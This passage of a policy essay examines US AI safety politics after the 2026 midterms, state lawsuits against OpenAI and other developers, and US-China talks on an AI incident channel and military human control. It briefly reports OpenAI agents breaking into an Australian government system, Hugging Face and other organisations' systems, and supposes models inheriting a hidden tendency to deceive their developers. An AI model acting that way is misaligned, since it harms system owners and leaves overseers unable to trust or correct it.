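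AI will have to compete with other issues for the House's time. House Democrats have promised a 100-day agenda that begins with health care and the prices of petrol and groceries, according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI, because it would take work from their own committees.

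### The votes Democrats lack

A safety law needs more support than the Democrats have. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member votes and every Democrat agrees, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
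| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A moderate bill could realistically win four Republican senators, since the FRONTIER Act already has a Republican sponsor. Overriding a veto would be much harder. The Senate voted almost unanimously against the moratorium on state laws, but that vote only removed a clause from a bill, and no similar majority has yet supported imposing a duty on developers.

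Congress can get around a veto by attaching safety rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, or by using its control of spending to give CAISI more money. Trump might also give way. He told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", and according to National Law Review, a bad election result could make Republicans reconsider their resistance to AI regulation. His administration had already moved towards tests and audits in 2026 without losing an election, though nearly all of them are voluntary.

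The election also made it much less likely that Congress will override state AI laws, because a majority in one house can block a bill. State laws will therefore probably survive until 2029 unless a court strikes them down or the states weaken them.

### Twenty-six months of AI progress

If Trump vetoes every safety law, the next chance to change federal policy comes when his successor takes office on 20 January 2029, about 26 months after the midterms. A common measure of AI progress, developed by METR, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

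Over 26 months, the length of task a model can do grows about 90-fold if it doubles every four months (2 to the power of 26/4), and about 13-fold if it doubles every seven. For illustration, the table starts from a model that can do two days' work, and it assumes that officials need 15 months to turn a law or order into working rules. Biden's Commerce Department worked on its reporting rule for frontier developers for almost that long and didn't finish.

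| Stage | Months after the midterms | Task length, doubling every 4 months | Task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterms, November 2026 | 0 | 2 days | 2 days |
| Congress passes a law, July 2027 | 8 | 8 days | 4 days |
| The law's rules take effect, October 2028 | 23 | 22 weeks | 4 weeks |
| New president, January 2029 | 26 | 36 weeks | 5 weeks |
| The new president's rules take effect, April 2030 | 41 | 9 years | 23 weeks |

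If the faster trend holds, a legislator voting in July 2027 would have in mind models that can do eight days' work, but the rules would first apply to models that can do five months' work, counting five working days to a week. A law with fixed tests could be out of date before it took effect, which is a good reason to let an agency update the tests.

The bottom row is not a forecast. The trend has depended on rapidly growing spending on chips and electricity, which can't keep growing at the same rate forever. The election is unlikely to stop that growth soon, since Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that analysts still expect heavy investment in 2027. Developers could slow down by choice, as OpenAI did in September, or speed up if AI takes over more of their research. The measure also comes mostly from tasks that are better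 defined than ordinary work.

Task length doesn't measure danger either. A model that can do tasks 90 times as long isn't 90 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, and some of the extra ability will help people who defend computers or test models. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that, even on the slow trend, the models the next president has to deal with will be very different from those that worried voters in 2026.

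### What states can do sooner

States can act before 2029. In November, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Some of these states may copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

State laws take time too. If a state copied Illinois's audit law in spring 2027, with the same delay of about 18 months, its first audits would come around the end of 2028, weeks before the next president took office. Rules that only require companies to publish or report information can take effect sooner.

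Republican states have also acted, so correcting policy doesn't always require a change of party. Florida, under a Republican governor and attorney general, was the first state to sue OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes this as defiance of Trump, who wants states to leave the industry alone. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI together in October were Republicans. One of them, Kris Kobach of Kansas, said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath."

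California sued OpenAI even though it has more to lose than any other state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That money might also make California reluctant to ask for anything that would stop the industry growing. Its suit asks for safer testing and doesn't seek a general halt.

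### The lawsuits against developers

A court can act much faster than Congress, because a single judge can issue an order and the president can't veto it. Four sets of plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict how companies develop AI.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | What the plaintiff wants the court to order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June; motion on 28 September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without outside oversight | Motion pending in mid-November |
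| Eight states | 14 October | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | Separate cases in eight state courts |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | No development or release of new models | Newly filed |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI | Changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models | No ruling by 17 November |

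The chatbot cases began with harm to users. Florida accused OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and harming children, and only later asked for limits on new models. The eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) make similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that their complaints share long identical passages, though each state filed separately. An eleventh state, Oregon, sued over child safety on 17 November for at least $2 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

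No statute gives state judges the job of approving AI models, so the plaintiffs rely on older, broader laws. Consumer law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets a court stop an activity that endangers a whole community. California argues that the possible harm to everyone who uses the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The nonprofits use much the same laws to demand far more. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they cite the cyberattacks and the companies' own statements that AI could one day destroy humanity.

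A temporary injunction would be the quickest remedy, since it takes effect before a trial. To get one, plaintiffs generally have to persuade the judge that they are likely to win and that waiting would do serious harm. Florida has filed a motion for a third-party safety review before OpenAI launches new models, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. More than six weeks later, the judge had not ruled, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models, and it could use that pause to argue that there is no emergency.

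Without an injunction, the courts may be no faster than an election. In October 2023, dozens of states sued Meta over harm to young users, and Meta reached its big settlement with the states in August 2026. If the October cases against OpenAI took as long, they would end in August 2029, seven months into the next presidency. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas, so new officials will decide whether to continue two of the eight suits.

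Fines alone are unlikely to have much effect, and an order to change OpenAI's testing would matter much more. California's complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named defendants, the 80 alleged incidents would bring a total penalty of $400,000, though a court could count violations differently.

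An order against OpenAI alone would mostly help its American competitors, some of which have weaker safety records. The nonprofits' suit avoids that problem by naming all five companies, but it would stop most American frontier development while Chinese developers continued. The eight-month American lead wouldn't last through a long trial. Florida's demand would delay American developers less if the reviews were quick, but the court would have to find experts and decide how safe a model has to be. Congress and specialist agencies are better suited to that decision, and the plaintiffs are asking judges to make it largely because nobody else has.

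Even without a ruling, lawsuits and the investigations behind them can uncover facts. OpenAI gave California the count of 80 incidents during the state's inquiry, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of refusing to give details. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over its records.

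### Harm that voters cannot undo

Policies can be reversed, but some of their effects are permanent. A new president could require developers to guard their models better, but couldn't recover weights that a foreign government had already stolen or withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who had downloaded it. Nor could an election undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. If people lost control of a highly capable AI system, they might have no chance to try a different policy.

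Deregulation can also do damage that is reversible at first but later becomes permanent. Suppose a company drops a safeguard in 2027 and a 2029 law requires it again. If nothing went wrong in between, the country has lost very little. But if the company used the unguarded model to train its successors, and they picked up a hidden tendency to deceive their developers, restoring the safeguard might not remove that tendency. Officials in 2027 couldn't tell which of these would happen.

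Entrenched power is even harder to vote out, because the people who hold it can interfere with the vote. The 2026 midterms are good evidence that American elections still worked. Republicans had redrawn some House districts mid-decade to protect their majority but lost it anyway, and Trump accepted the result. But AI had not yet reduced the number of people whose cooperation a president needs.

### Safety rules can be undone too

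Elections can reverse AI regulation as well as deregulation. Biden's executive order on AI had been in place for less than 15 months when Trump revoked it on his first day in office. States also reverse their own AI rules, as Colorado did with its AI law.

Suppose, as a simplification, that two parties alternate in power every four years and only one of them keeps safety rules. A serious danger that arrived at a random time would have an even chance of coming when there were no rules. This system is safer than one that never has rules, but much less safe than it looks in the years with rules. Anyone who dismisses Trump's record because it is temporary should also dismiss a more careful president's record for the same reason.

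Laws last longer than executive orders. The hurdles that make it hard for Democrats to pass a safety law in 2027 would make it just as hard for a later Congress to repeal one. A country that wants to keep its safety rules would therefore do better to pass even a modest law than to rely on an executive order. But a bad law would also be hard to repeal, so a federal law barring states from regulating AI could stay in force for many years after voters turned against it.

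Frequent reversals would also give China less reason to match an American slowdown. If a new president made American companies slow down in 2029, Chinese officials would have to consider that the next president might tell those companies to speed up again in 2033. They might even use the American pause to get ahead before the policy changed.

### How quickly China changes course

China's government can regulate AI without the 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate. Its rules on AI companions took effect about three months after regulators issued them. If China's leaders decided that frontier models were too dangerous, they could probably stop public releases within days by withholding approval.

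However, they can be very slow to decide that a policy has failed. China kept its one-child policy from about 1980 until the end of 2015, although in the early 1990s the birth rate had fallen below the level needed to keep the population stable. Its strict Covid controls show both tendencies. The government kept them for almost three years, then dropped most of them in December 2022, within two weeks of large street protests. The change was so abrupt that hospitals were badly prepared for the wave of infections that followed.

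Americans usually find out about a failure sooner than people in China do, but their government then takes longer to act. Which system corrects AI policy faster would depend on the kind of warning. After an undeniable public disaster, China might well have new rules in force first. If the warning were a few odd test results inside one company, an American evaluator or employee would have a better chance of making them public, while a Chinese official might have good reasons to keep them quiet.

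The American system has a much clearer advantage against abuse of power. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi Jinping has no fixed date for leaving office, and a policy he supports can last as long as he does. Chinese citizens also have no legal way to take control of the legislature from him, whereas American voters took it from Trump in November 2026.

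## Whether the United States would use a lead to make international agreements

American voters can make American developers more careful but have no say over Chinese ones. Some people therefore defend an American lead as a position from which the United States could negotiate safety rules for both countries. Amodei's September 2026 essay ends with a step of this kind. The Trump administration has moved further towards such negotiations than its speeches suggest. In September 2026 it agreed to hold talks with China about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. But by early December it had announced no limit on what developers in either country may build.

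### How a lead affects bargaining

A lead in AI makes it easier for a country to negotiate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions with Beijing. The leading country also has things to offer, such as better chips or its methods for testing models. It can give up a few weeks without falling behind, a risk that a country level with its rival might not take.

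But a leader also has less reason to accept limits, and its rival has more reason to suspect them. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China needs 16 months to reach the present American level. Americans might consider that an equal sacrifice, while Chinese officials might object that it keeps them in second place for twice as long. If the United States instead let China catch up before both slowed down, it would give up the lead that was supposed to be its bargaining power. Rules on testing and incident reports avoid most of this problem because they hardly change who is ahead.

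In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in a deal, but China may value them less than it did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports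 these remarks, and also that the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent treated chips as part of the competition rather than as something China could earn by accepting safety rules.

### Paris, New York and New Delhi

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration in favour of safe, inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed it. The refusal is weak evidence of carelessness, because the declaration was not binding and barely addressed the worst accidents. Britain complained that it did too little on national security.

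Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence. He told the other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," objected to foreign rules that burden American technology companies, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian states.

At the United Nations the administration has mostly opposed new institutions. In September 2025 Trump did tell the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to check compliance. But the next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel can't regulate anyone,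 so the United States opposed even a shared source of evidence.

Later that month Kratsios repeated the rejection of global governance at the AI summit in New Delhi, where he also promoted exports of American AI. This time the United States and China both signed the closing declaration, which was voluntary. The administration seems willing to sign a general statement if it likes the wording, but not to give an international body any authority over American developers.

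### The September agreement

Bilateral talks with China fit this position better because they don't require a new institution. Brundage and Werner predicted in April 2025 that Trump might find it easier than his predecessors did to reach a deal with Beijing. They argued that a government that no longer prioritizes a liberal international order has fewer other disputes to settle with China before the two can cooperate on a particular danger.

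Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led an exchange on AI during trade talks in September 2026. The Chinese side described it as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). It was the first dialogue on AI under Trump. Chinese reports call it the first of any kind, but Biden's officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting did not lead to regular talks.

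Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except for what they call the technology. Neither text defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House did not say when the channel would start working or what information the two sides would share.

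### What happened in November

Ahead of the next meeting, Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful without much reducing the American lead. American methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen could fill a gap in China's reviews, which are mostly political.

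Chinese commentators had a longer list. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens if one side doesn't. It also said more countries should have a voice, which is harder to reconcile with the American position.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The best-known result is an understanding about military AI, which the two governments describe differently.

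| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Date of the next exchange, as announced in September | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | No major military operation without a person involved | AI should remain under human control; no specific military limits |

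The American account of the military understanding comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Chinese officials have neither publicly contradicted Bessent's version nor committed themselves to it.

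His version is also vague. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Centrum.cz asks whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

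Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more and would reduce a serious danger if both armies followed it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would push armies to automate and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also note that the Soviet Union once built a system to help launch its missiles if its leaders had been killed. But a promise to involve a person is hard to check from outside, and an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends would technically satisfy it.

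聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed the separate exchange between officials for 27 November. There seems to be no public account of that meeting or of any result, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most practical part of the agreement. If an AI agent being tested in California broke into a Shanghai hospital's computers, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and have to guess whether anyone had ordered it. A quick, credible message from Washington could stop them from retaliating. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents have already entered an Australian government system.

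But American officials can only pass on what they know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. The federal government still has no such binding system. In July OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. During that week, American officials could not have used a hotline to warn another government about OpenAI's role, even if everyone had been honest.

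American deregulation directly weakens the bargaining argument. A president who wanted to use the lead to get better incident reports from China would have to offer the same in return, but couldn't promise reports from companies that are free to withhold them. China has stricter reporting requirements than the United States.

Reporting is also risky for the country that does it, because an honest report may reveal what an unreleased model can do or how its developer failed to contain it. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if the two sides find a way to protect such information. They might start with accidents that have already done visible harm in the other country, since reporting these would reveal the least.

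### The response to calls for a slowdown

A growing number of people in the AI industry want development to slow down, which an agreement on incidents would not achieve. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026 with signatures from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. The signatories were self-selected, so their number doesn't show what most people in the industry think. But they work for the companies that a slower pace would affect, so it is hard to dismiss them as ignorant of the technology or hostile to it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might not keep control of a vastly superior AI and asked researchers to leave the "default path".

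Trump has rejected these calls. In September, two days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, he said that restraining AI took only a smart president. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also called for care. When he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So far the lead has made him more willing to talk, but he has also cited it as a reason not to accept limits.

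### Self-policing or a treaty

The administration's supporters can argue that domestic self-policing is much faster than diplomacy. The White House Accord set deadlines for companies about three months after they signed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force. An AI treaty on the same schedule, with talks starting in January 2027, would not take effect until late 2031. For the United States to join, two-thirds of the senators voting would also have to approve it. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

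Verification would be difficult too. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capabilities, and that even developers' measurements are imprecise. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking the use of computing power instead. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Computing power is easier to observe than a model's abilities, but a developer that found a more efficient training method could build a more dangerous model without using more computing power.

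These are good reasons not to wait for a treaty, but self-policing by American companies doesn't restrain Chinese developers. Some agreements also take effect quickly. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was working about ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement for it in June 1963. By comparison, neither the United States nor China appeared to have announced that their AI channel was in use ten weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on it.

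US states might act sooner than the federal government. 玉渊谭天 quotes Jerry McNerney, the California state senator behind SB 813, as suggesting that California could build trust with China first and let others follow. California can't make a treaty, but it has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese authorities and could do something similar for AI testing. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, proposes that the national talks turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. An American delegation would find that much harder to discuss, because the federal government has no such requirements.

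### Whether Washington missed its chance

Brundage and Werner warned in April 2025 that the best time for a deal was before Beijing fully mobilised its industry to develop AI. The two governments held their first exchange under Trump 17 months later. In the meantime, Chinese companies made many more of their own chips, which reduced what Washington could offer, and American officials often described AI as a race to win. Critics can reasonably say that the United States wasted a period when it had more to bargain with.

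It is less clear that China would have accepted much in 2025. The break-ins of 2026 gave both governments a concrete reason to talk, and 玉渊谭天 found people on both sides more optimistic in the autumn than a few months earlier. The Pentagon's tone has also softened. On 1 December its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Brundage and Werner had asked for this kind of reassurance. The two armed forces are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements inside the administration have slowed the talks.

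### Which governments foreigners trust

Other countries would have to adopt American safety rules for them to work worldwide, and many people outside the United States don't trust it to regulate AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 other countries, as well as Americans. It asked how much they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. These are the medians across all 25 countries, which count each country equally whatever its population:

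| Who would regulate AI | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

In Pew's survey, the United States did better than China but much worse than the European Union, which has few frontier developers and a comprehensive AI law. The answers probably reflect more than opinions of AI policy, since few people know much about it and many may have answered according to whether they like a country. The question was also about regulation, so someone could distrust American regulators and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Pew asked it before most of the events of 2026, and the answers may have changed since OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems.
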